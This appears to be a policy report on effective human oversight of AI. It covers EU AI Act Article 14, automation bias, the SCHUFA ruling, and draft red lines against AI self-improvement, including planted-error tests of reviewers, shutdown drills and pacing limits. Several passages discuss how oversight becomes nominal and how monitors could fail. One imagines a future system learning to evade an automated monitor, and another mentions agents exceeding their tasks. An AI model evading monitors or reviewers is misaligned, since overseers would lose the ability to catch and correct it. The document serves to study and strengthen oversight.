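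Their main concern is that paragraph 4(b) requires a supplier only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, not to reduce it. A supplier could easily conclude that a sentence in the manual or a banner on the screen is enough. Such a warning may help, but in the experiments on automation bias, people who had been warned or trained still missed a large share of errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provision should require measures that work, because Article 14 as a whole demands effective oversight. They also point out that some of the most promising measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making overseers more aware of it.

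Naming only one bias may also have side effects. People sometimes distrust an algorithm that they ought to follow, as the Italian and German recruiters and bankers did. If the law addresses only overseers who trust a system too much, suppliers have a reason to encourage distrust, for example by having the system label its own output as doubtful. This harms the employer that uses the system and the people affected when an overseer reverses a correct decision. A tenant entitled to help with her rent could lose it if a clerk overrides a correct approval to show his independence.

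Laux and Ruschemeier consider the possible justification that lawmakers may have been willing to accept some human mistakes to keep decisions in human hands. This fits the Act's purpose for oversight, which is to control AI's risks rather than get the best average result. The choice is defensible, but nobody seems to have argued for it openly during drafting, and an overseer who rejects outputs at random gives humans little control over decisions anyway.

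### Who answers for a missed error

Suppose the Act covers the rent office. The software mistakes the pensioner's yearly pension for a monthly one, and the clerk approves the resulting refusal. The supplier had warned about automation bias in the manual, and the city had sent the clerk on a course and given him the authority to reject decisions. The supplier and the city can each say that they did their part and that the clerk was careless.

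According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the city, as deployer, controls the workload, the training and much of the social pressure, and the bias occurs in its office. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties because the Act follows EU product-safety law, which concentrates on whoever puts a product on the market. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if awareness of the bias matters enough to appear in Article 14, the competence and support that Article 26 requires should include it, as far as the deployer controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

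Proving a violation would be harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. Criminal courts often establish intent, but they seldom have to decide whether someone was paying attention to a screen. One wrong approval proves little, since attentive clerks also make mistakes. Psychologists identify automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but repeating a city's oversight process as an experiment would cost more than most lawsuits are worth. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer had been told and check the time stamps on past decisions. A record of 600 approvals at 48-second intervals would be good evidence about the conditions of oversight, even if nobody could show what the clerk was thinking at the time.

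Sometimes the parties will not even agree that there was an error. In one example, taken from earlier work by Langer and colleagues, the supplier of a hiring system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's and misses the target. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has relied less on such ratios than on context, so missing the supplier's target does not establish that the selection was unfair. It is difficult to show that bias led the overseer to a wrong decision when nobody knows which decision was right.

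Under these conditions, the clerk is a convenient person to blame. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such people. They take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The EDPS advises organisations not to use overseers as a fallback when a system fails.

### When a human decision counts as automated

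EU data-protection law had to deal with nominal oversight before the AI Act existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person consents. An obvious way to avoid the rule was to have an employee approve each result.

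The EU's Court of Justice made this method much less safe in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. It argued that only the bank made a decision, because SCHUFA lends no money. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency could say that the bank had decided, and the bank often could not explain a score it had not calculated.

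Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that this holds even when the bank's employee has real power to decide differently. The court examined the whole process of granting the loan and asked what determined the outcome. Its question is close to the tracking test for nominal oversight, which is whether the approval would have been the same whatever the system had proposed.

They conclude that an organisation could satisfy both Article 14 and Article 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The city might give its clerk a good screen, a training course and full authority, and he might still follow the software. The tenant could then invoke her GDPR rights as if no clerk had been involved. The EDPS similarly recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations presume the process is automated and design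 their safeguards accordingly. Its example is a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers formally decided who went into custody and who went to rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

The judgment is a limited model for oversight because its test is how strongly a decision depends on a score, and even a careful clerk will agree with accurate software most of the time. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it remains unclear how much human involvement is required, and that outsiders can rarely prove that a human made a given decision. Article 22 also protects individuals only from decisions about them, so it does not cover an engineer's approval of a new AI model, which is not a decision about any particular person.

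### Whether to require human oversight at all

Some critics think that rules like Article 14 wrongly assume people can oversee these systems effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse because officials can answer objections to a faulty system by saying that a human checks every decision. Oversight gives the public a false sense of security, makes it easier to adopt systems that could not be defended on their own merits, and helps agencies and suppliers avoid blame for the harm.

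An outside check can make a system look respectable without having any power over it, as happened with Britain's exam results in 2020. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual had an external advisory group that could not change how the algorithm was applied.

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his proposal as requiring an institution to justify and evaluate the system, followed by democratic review and approval. In the rent office, the city would have to show that software should help make these decisions at all. If it relied on clerks to catch errors, it would need evidence that clerks in those conditions do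 catch them. The public could object before any tenant received a refusal.

This rightly puts the burden on the organisation that wants to use the system, not on the clerk who has to work with it. It also avoids most of the problems of proof, because the city would have to produce its evidence before adopting the software. The weakness is that oversight decays after the one-time approval. A city could present excellent evidence about its 25 clerks and then delegate most of their work to the software in small yearly steps. An institutional review would have to be repeated to catch that, and later reviews could become a formality.

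The EDPS wants to keep individual overseers, but it also addresses many of its recommendations to organisations. It asks for decent working conditions, enough time for review, regular audits and checks on samples of decisions. It also proposes using feedback from the people the decisions affect, which is easy to overlook. The pensioner, for example, would have spotted the mistake in her income immediately.

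### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody knows how well it works. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force a week before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers fast-tracked the law to beat the deadline. The duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety parts.

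The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. It is reasonable to give companies time to read a standard before they have to meet it, but the delay also means that no regulator has fined anyone for ineffective oversight under Article 14, and no court has said what "effectively" means.

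Some systems will get longer than that. A company that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2028 that was not designed for effective oversight. The Commission may also limit the requirements, including Article 14, for some products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

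Much will depend on the technical standard for oversight. At the European Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised" standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specifications. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects whose standards are still in development.

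In October 2025, the standards bodies tried to speed up their work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies also paused unrelated new projects and allowed drafts that do well in public consultation to skip the usual final vote. The first resulting standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

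The oversight standard is further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The drafters must address comments from all participating countries before a final version can appear, so the end-of-year target looks difficult. Meanwhile, some national authorities have written their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency.

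The draft's table of contents, as described by DIN, is encouraging. It has clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, none of which Article 14 mentions. It distinguishes reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously, and it has a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also has clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, which suggests that someone on the committee thought telling people about the bias was not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier had described empirical tests of each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubted that the EU would be willing to require them. The headings do not show how demanding the draft's test is, or whether the supplier could run it on its own staff without the distractions of real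 use.

The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of their use. One exemption covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies, though it must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support an assessor may still sway her through automation bias, a risk that Article 14 addresses. If the supplier's judgement is wrong, Article 14 never applies and nobody has to warn her about this bias.

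### The engineer's case falls outside Article 14

Article 14 does not apply to the engineer's monthly approval when an AI laboratory uses a model to help design its successor. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not AI research. Even if the list included AI research, the Act generally exempts research and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market.

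Loss of control falls under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the full amended text, shows the two sets of rules in separate chapters. Both sets can apply to the same product. If the city's supplier built its rent software on a language model, Article 14 would protect the clerk who oversees the software but not the engineers who approved the underlying model.

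Article 55, one of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from theft. These duties concern the model and the company's procedures. Article 55 has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14, and it does not require the person who approves a new model to understand the proposal or have time to read it.

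The Code of Practice, which names loss of control as a systemic risk, comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at each level of the organisation and to give those people adequate resources. The Code also calls for qualified teams to evaluate models. A laboratory that took this seriously would probably notice that its engineer was struggling. But a company can assign responsibility to somebody who cannot exercise it, and qualified evaluators help only if whoever signs off can understand their reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, and in this summer's amendments the European Parliament and Council described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

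The Act's rules about overseers are therefore more detailed where one mistake harms a tenant or a job applicant than where a mistake might be irreversible. This is understandable, because a high-risk system has a known purpose and a person using it, so lawmakers could picture the overseer. A general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, so it made more sense to regulate the company that builds it. Lawmakers also drafted the original rules before AI did much AI research, when the engineer's job of overseeing that research barely existed.

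If lawmakers extended Articles 14 and 26 to her, her power to refuse would satisfy paragraph 4(d). Paragraphs 4(a) and 4(c) would be harder to satisfy, because she cannot understand parts of the proposal or interpret many of its test results. Her company would have to give her better tools, more training or simpler proposals. If none of these worked, then on a strict reading of the first paragraph, people could not effectively oversee the system, and the company could not lawfully use it for this purpose. On a looser reading, she would continue signing because the company had done whatever was "appropriate and proportionate".

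Even on the strict reading, both articles concern what an overseer is able to do, and neither explicitly requires her to examine anything before approving it. If the company made every proposal intelligible and the engineer signed them all unread, the company could still argue that it had met its obligations. A court that followed Laux and Ruschemeier would answer that oversight that never works is not effective, whatever the overseer could have done. The first such case is at least a year away and will concern a different kind of system.

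## Writing a red line that protects meaningful oversight

The red lines are still proposals, so their drafters can change the wording, whereas a court can only interpret the words that lawmakers wrote. The Beijing ban on self-improvement depends on "explicit human approval", so a drafter who wanted to protect meaningful oversight could start by defining "approval".

### Defining approval

A treaty could recognise an approval only if it comes from a named person who is free to refuse, has the full proposal and its test results, and has had a minimum time to examine them. That person would also have to write down their reasons, and the laboratory would have to record refusals as well as approvals.

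An inspector could check much of this from documents. Logs record when a proposal arrived, when the engineer opened it and when she signed it. Personnel files might show that the last engineer to refuse to sign lost his bonus.

The record of refusals should include what happened after each one, because a company can keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous proposal, and the company submits it unchanged to five of them in turn. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the company gets approval about two times in three. A refusal should therefore stand until the proposal changes or a more senior person overrules it in writing.

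A company could still meet this definition in name only. It could send the engineer 5,000 pages, wait the required four weeks, and have her sign a paragraph of reasons that an AI system drafted. The documents would all be in order, so the inspector would have to question her about the proposal without her notes. Her answers would be harder to fake than a log, but also harder to score.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

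A more direct check is to see whether the reviewer catches bad outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of enforcing Article 14. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the overseer has had training, knows that she may trust the AI too much, and has a stop button. An auditor who tests empirically has overseers monitor the system for a set time and records whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. Checklists are cheaper, but an office can satisfy one without effective oversight, and someone can always add another item about skills or shift lengths.

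Under a red line, an independent inspector could write dangerous faults into some proposals and mix them, unannounced, with real ones. The laboratory could let AI systems work on their successors only while its reviewers caught at least, say, 80% of the faults. Airports use a similar method to test screeners. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and records whether the screener notices. The rule would also have to limit wrongful refusals, or a reviewer could pass by refusing everything. The inspector would need a way to withdraw a planted proposal as soon as somebody approved it.

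The test needs many planted faults to be fair. With ten faults and a pass mark of eight, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults on average would fail about a third of the time, while one who catches only half would pass about 5% of the time. With 100 faults and a pass mark of 70, more than 99% of reviewers who catch 80% on average would pass, but only 2% or 3% of those who catch 60% would.

A rent office could easily plant 100 errors in a year. The engineer sees one proposal a month, so 100 planted proposals would take more than eight years even if she never saw a real one. The inspector could put several faults in each proposal or test her on a batch of old proposals. But faults in the same proposal are not independent, because a reviewer who never opens the file misses all of them.

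Langer and colleagues list other difficulties. The tests need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after every system update or change of staff. The engineer's systems change every month, so a pass in January is weak evidence that oversight still works in December. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Planting spoiled proposals avoids that problem because the inspector knows which ones she spoiled, but she can plant only the kinds of danger she can think of.

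A laboratory that controlled its own test could make it meaningless by planting obvious faults, warning the reviewers, or putting its best people on duty. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company invents afterwards. Fixing a minimum detection rate in advance would make that harder. Nobody has good evidence for what the minimum should be, though, and 80% is ambitious given that the programmers who supervised a coding agent caught about 40% of its hidden defects.

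### Reserved decisions and shutdown drills

Some decisions may be too important to delegate. A red line could reserve a short list of decisions for people, such as whether to start training a successor, weaken a safeguard, or give a system access to the tools that monitor it. This protects against gradual delegation, because a manager could not quietly hand a reserved decision to the software during a yearly review.

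An inspector could verify part of this technically by checking which accounts have permission to start a training run, then trying to start one from an AI system's account to see whether it fails. A laboratory might require two employees to insert physical security keys. But if they insert their keys on a system's recommendation without examining that recommendation, the decision is only nominally reserved for people.

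Earlier steps can also settle a decision reserved for humans. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, fears that AI's speed could endanger human oversight of the plans behind key decisions as well as the decisions themselves. A president with sole authority to order a nuclear launch might still have only a few minutes to choose among options that software had prepared.

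Shutdown drills test the power to stop an AI system. An inspector picks a date, gives the laboratory no warning, and times how long it takes to halt a system. The result is easy to verify, and the laboratory can't fake it for long if the inspector also chooses the system. Otherwise, the laboratory could prepare by keeping an unimportant copy ready to switch off.

An ordinary drill begins with an order to stop, so it tests whether the switch works but not whether anyone would know when to use it. If the drill began with a planted sign of trouble instead, the inspector could measure how long staff took to notice the sign and decide whether to use the switch. Noticing and deciding accounted for most of the delay before the attack on Hugging Face.

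Drills can also show how much an institution depends on a system. If the rent software had stopped when the office still had its original 25 clerks, they could have made every decision by hand. After ten years of delegation, the three clerks who still examine cases could make only 72 of the day's 600 decisions, so 88% of applicants would get no decision that day. Yearly drills would have shown the city this decline while it still had most of its clerks.

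### Evaluators inside the laboratory

None of these checks lets an outsider observe a laboratory's day-to-day work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law provide for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. He says Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

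Such evaluators could sit with the engineer while she reviews a proposal and notice that she reads only the summary, a fact the records omit. Bollinger and colleagues recommend monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does, because operators can hand over authority without intending to.

An inspector could check the evaluators' contracts to see who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what they may publish, and could also check which of their requests for information the company refused. The oversight would be nominal if the company chose friendly evaluators and gave them summaries written by the system they were evaluating. Even independent evaluators might come to trust the system after two years on site, for the same reasons the staff do, so a treaty could require them to rotate.

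Bollinger and colleagues call steady funding from outside the industry the most useful structural change for independent monitoring. They are discussing an international network of monitors, but much the same concern applies to an evaluator whose salary depends on the laboratory's goodwill.

### Limits on pace

An engineer with only an afternoon to approve a proposal needs more time, but her company may not give it to her while its competitors continue. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about this kind of pressure. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers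 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Within days, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now. Clarke calls the request vague, and the letter doesn't specify who would set the pace. But it is unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for tools to restrain it.

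Two months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, adds that he suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

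If the engineer has four hours to read a 5,000-page proposal, she can spend about three seconds on each page. A 60-day wait, with about 43 working days, would give her about four minutes a page. If her company takes a month to build each model, a 60-day wait would also reduce the number of new models from twelve a year to about four, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about three. A flaw would then have fewer chances to pass from one model to the next before anyone finds it.

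An inspector can check dates more easily than understanding, but would also have to establish that nobody used the new model to work on its successor during the wait, which is difficult when AI writes most of a laboratory's code. A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps. If the wait applies only to models at least 20% stronger than the one before, by some agreed measure, a company could build five models in a row, each 8% stronger than the last, and end up with one 47% stronger than the model it started from without ever waiting. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that went through the full wait.

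Above all, a waiting period gives people time to review a proposal but doesn't require them to use it. With a 90-day wait, a laboratory could leave the proposal unopened until the last day and then sign it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. He had already argued more broadly in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told CBS News that fears of harm from AI were becoming "a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

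Anthropic would gain if rules froze its lead, so the charge of capture deserves an answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much more worried than Sacks about an unregulated race, but he notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The wait would burden the leading companies most, since only they have models much stronger than any before. Audits and evaluators are more likely to burden small rivals, because part of their cost is the same whatever a company's size. Whether the plan amounts to capture therefore depends largely on who sets the thresholds and picks the evaluators, and the companies should do neither.

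Liability has a different limitation. It gives a company good reason to be careful only if a court still exists that can make the company pay for the harm it causes, and the company has enough money to pay. Neither is certain after a serious loss of control. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that complying with the new rules should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and argues that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

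### Three drafts of the self-improvement ban

The hard case for the Beijing clause was the manager who signs an AI system's two-page summary of its research on a successor. A drafter could rewrite the clause in several ways to cover this case.

An informed-approval version might read:

> No AI system may develop a more capable successor unless a named person has approved the project. That person must be free to refuse, must have had the full proposal and its test results for at least twenty working days, and must record her reasons.

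The manager has seen only the summary, so the laboratory is in breach. But it can comply within a month by sending her the full proposal, even if she ignores it.

A tested-approval version would concentrate on results:

> No developer may let an AI system develop a more capable successor unless, in the past three months, the developer's review process has caught at least 80% of the dangerous faults that an independent inspector planted in similar proposals, and has rejected no more than 10% of sound proposals.

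If the manager signs whatever she receives and nobody else checks it, the laboratory fails the test and has to stop, no matter how many pages she had or how long she kept them. The laboratory may improve its review process in any way that works, including by using other AI systems.

A waiting-period version would combine time with outside judgement:

> No developer may use a much more capable AI system to develop a successor until 90 days after an independent evaluator gains full access to it. The evaluator must first confirm that the people responsible can explain the main risks without the system's help, and can stop the work.

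Under this version, the manager's signature has no effect. If she can only repeat the summary when the evaluator questions her, the laboratory has to wait longer or find someone who understands the project.

| What happens in the laboratory | Informed approval | Tested approval | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager signs the system's two-page summary | Breach | Breach, unless other checks catch the faults | Breach, unless others responsible can explain the risks |
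| She has the full proposal for twenty days and signs it unread | Complies | Breach, unless other checks catch the faults | Breach, if the evaluator questions her properly |
| She reads little, but a separate automated monitor catches nearly all the faults | Complies if the paperwork is in order | Complies | Probably a breach |
| She understands the project thoroughly, but no inspector has tested her | Complies | Breach until she passes a test | Complies after 90 days |

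The tested-approval version comes closest to protecting the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent harm, but a laboratory could pass even if no person understands what it is building. The waiting-period version protects human understanding more directly but relies heavily on one evaluator's judgement. She might also have to rely on AI systems to read the evidence, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. A cautious drafter might require both, though this would place a considerable burden on the laboratory.

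AI systems already help to build other AI systems, so under all three drafts somebody has to decide how much help counts as "developing" a successor. The word "fully" creates a similar problem in the Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other experts issued at the end of a conference at the Vatican in July 2026. Clarke reports that it recommends preventing "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless there are means to monitor and halt such systems. The manager's signature might be enough to show that the process is not fully automated. Even if the process does count as fully automated, the laboratory only needs to have the means to monitor and halt the system, and it could have them without ever using them.

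### What "meaningful human control" achieved

Diplomats have been trying to write this sort of requirement into international law for autonomous weapons, which are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the argument has been about whether the law requires "meaningful human control" over their use.

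The phrase gave supporters of regulation a common demand and kept the human role at the centre of the debate. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states have also agreed in the talks that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has grown for banning weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restricting the rest. But states have not agreed on which weapons fall into each group, or on how much a person must do to be in control.

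States resist definitions partly because each word affects which of their weapons a future agreement would cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to include only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, partly because a broader one might cover guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, so listing both could make the category too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it so that weapons that only injure people or damage property would also be covered. Bruun and colleagues trace these apparently technical disputes to states' vested interests in how broad the talks should be.

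The legal status of human control is also disputed. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider it an implicit requirement of existing law. The United States considers it useful guidance on how to follow the law, but not a legal duty. If Austria is right, a state that uses a weapon without such control may already be breaking the law, even if it never signs a new treaty.

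In 2025 the chair of the talks proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states endorsed the phrase and agreed that the necessary level of control depends on how and where the weapon is used. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether the phrase would require control during design as well as use. The compromise has the same weakness as "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14, since a state can accept it without committing to any particular level of control.

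In September 2026, as the group of experts tried to finish its report, American and Russian diplomats had safeguards removed from the text, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI selects, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The deletions also included requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, according to the Post's account as relayed by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and they edited the text so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Those delegations still had the right to object to every change, but like the rent clerk, they had too little time to use their formal power.

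Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated states' progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

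The CCW works by consensus, though, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the week. By 2 a.m. on the last night, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to keep working on an instrument, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

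This is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty to protect meaningful oversight. States could agree that people must stay responsible, but they dropped the requirement for a person to review the target, which specified what responsible people must do. A coalition can unite around a vague phrase for years without doing the hard negotiation. The phrase was not the only obstacle, though, since Russia also objected to the word "negotiate", which has nothing to do with the definition of control.

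Supporters could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, or take them outside the UN, as the states behind the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did. Such a treaty can establish a norm without the largest powers, but it would do less to restrain self-improvement, because the most advanced laboratories are in the United States and their closest rivals are in China. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit signed a declaration on military AI, and that neither the United States nor China did. The United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, partly because it feared a step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

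### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one decision that should be reserved for humans. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would disagree with this, but even so, reaching the agreement took considerable diplomatic effort.

The commitment is political and is not backed by a treaty or inspections. It covers only the decision to use the weapons. Neither president promised to keep AI out of the systems that detect an incoming attack or prepare the list of targets. Nor did they say how much time or information the decision-maker must have. A leader would comply with the wording even if they had six minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning and would have ordered a launch regardless of the evidence behind it.

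The Rome Declaration goes further by calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. Such a treaty would extend the protection to some of the steps before the final decision, but negotiators would have to define "reckless" as well as "meaningful".

The 2024 statement is an encouraging precedent for drafters of AI red lines, but for a narrow clause. Rivals can agree to reserve a decision for people when each already wants people to make it. Agreeing to limit AI self-improvement is harder, because a laboratory expects to gain by delegating more of its research to AI.

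### Objections to a stricter red line

A ban on self-improvement could say that an approval counts only if the review process has passed an agreed test, with the details in an annex that experts could update. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. It states its basic prohibition in a few lines and leaves the inspection procedures to a long annex. This approach partly answers an objection diplomats might raise, that rival governments can verify only simple rules and tests of human reviewers are complex. A planted-error test also produces a number, which is easier to compare across countries than an inspector's impression of whether an engineer understood.

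Access is the harder part, because a Chinese inspector who planted faults in an American laboratory's proposals would have to read some of its most valuable secrets. Testing reviewers on invented proposals, at a site that both governments supervise, would reduce the exposure but make the test less realistic. A first agreement between rivals may therefore have to settle for simpler bans. National regulators could start testing at home, where access is easier.

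Another objection is that a slow decline in oversight calls for ordinary regulation, because bans are suited to sudden acts. The objection holds for most offices. If a city lets its checks on rent decisions weaken, regulators can order it to restore them under rules like Article 14, or repeat the institutional reviews that Green recommends. An absolute ban would be out of proportion to the harm.

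It is less convincing for decisions that people may be unable to reverse, since a regulator's order would come too late. Drafters can also fix the lack of a clear date by making permission depend on a test result that expires. If the result expires after three months, a laboratory that continues the next day has crossed the line on a known date, even if its engineer's understanding declined gradually.

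Critics of human oversight would say that people are a weak safeguard and that a red line should protect a better one. They have good evidence, including Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. The tested-approval draft allows for this by setting a standard for the whole review process, regardless of which parts are human.

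But an inspector would then need to know whether the human reviewers contribute anything. If an automated monitor catches 85% of the planted faults and the reviewers catch none, the laboratory passes a test that requires catching 80%, even though nobody is really overseeing the system. If a later system learned to evade the monitor, no one would be ready to notice. The inspector could guard against this by sending some planted faults straight to the reviewers and setting a separate minimum for how many they must catch.

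Outcome limits would forbid certain levels of harm, however a developer prevents them. Their advantage is that nobody has to measure attention or understanding. They work well when the harm is visible and a society can recover from it, as with pollution, but they are much less useful against an outcome that must not happen even once. Monitoring from outside the laboratories could provide some earlier warning. Bollinger and colleagues' experts recommend looking for agents that do far more than their task requires or use very sophisticated methods for trivial goals, and watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. Yet they conclude that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, so outside monitoring would supplement people inside the laboratories rather than replace them.

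A strict test might also forbid useful systems. If reviewers can't reach 80%, a laboratory could have to stop developing a model that would have helped to cure diseases, while its rivals in countries outside the agreement would not stop. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. The drafts can only limit these drawbacks. They restrict AI systems from developing their successors, so hospitals and scientists could keep using existing models, and people could still build better ones, though more slowly.

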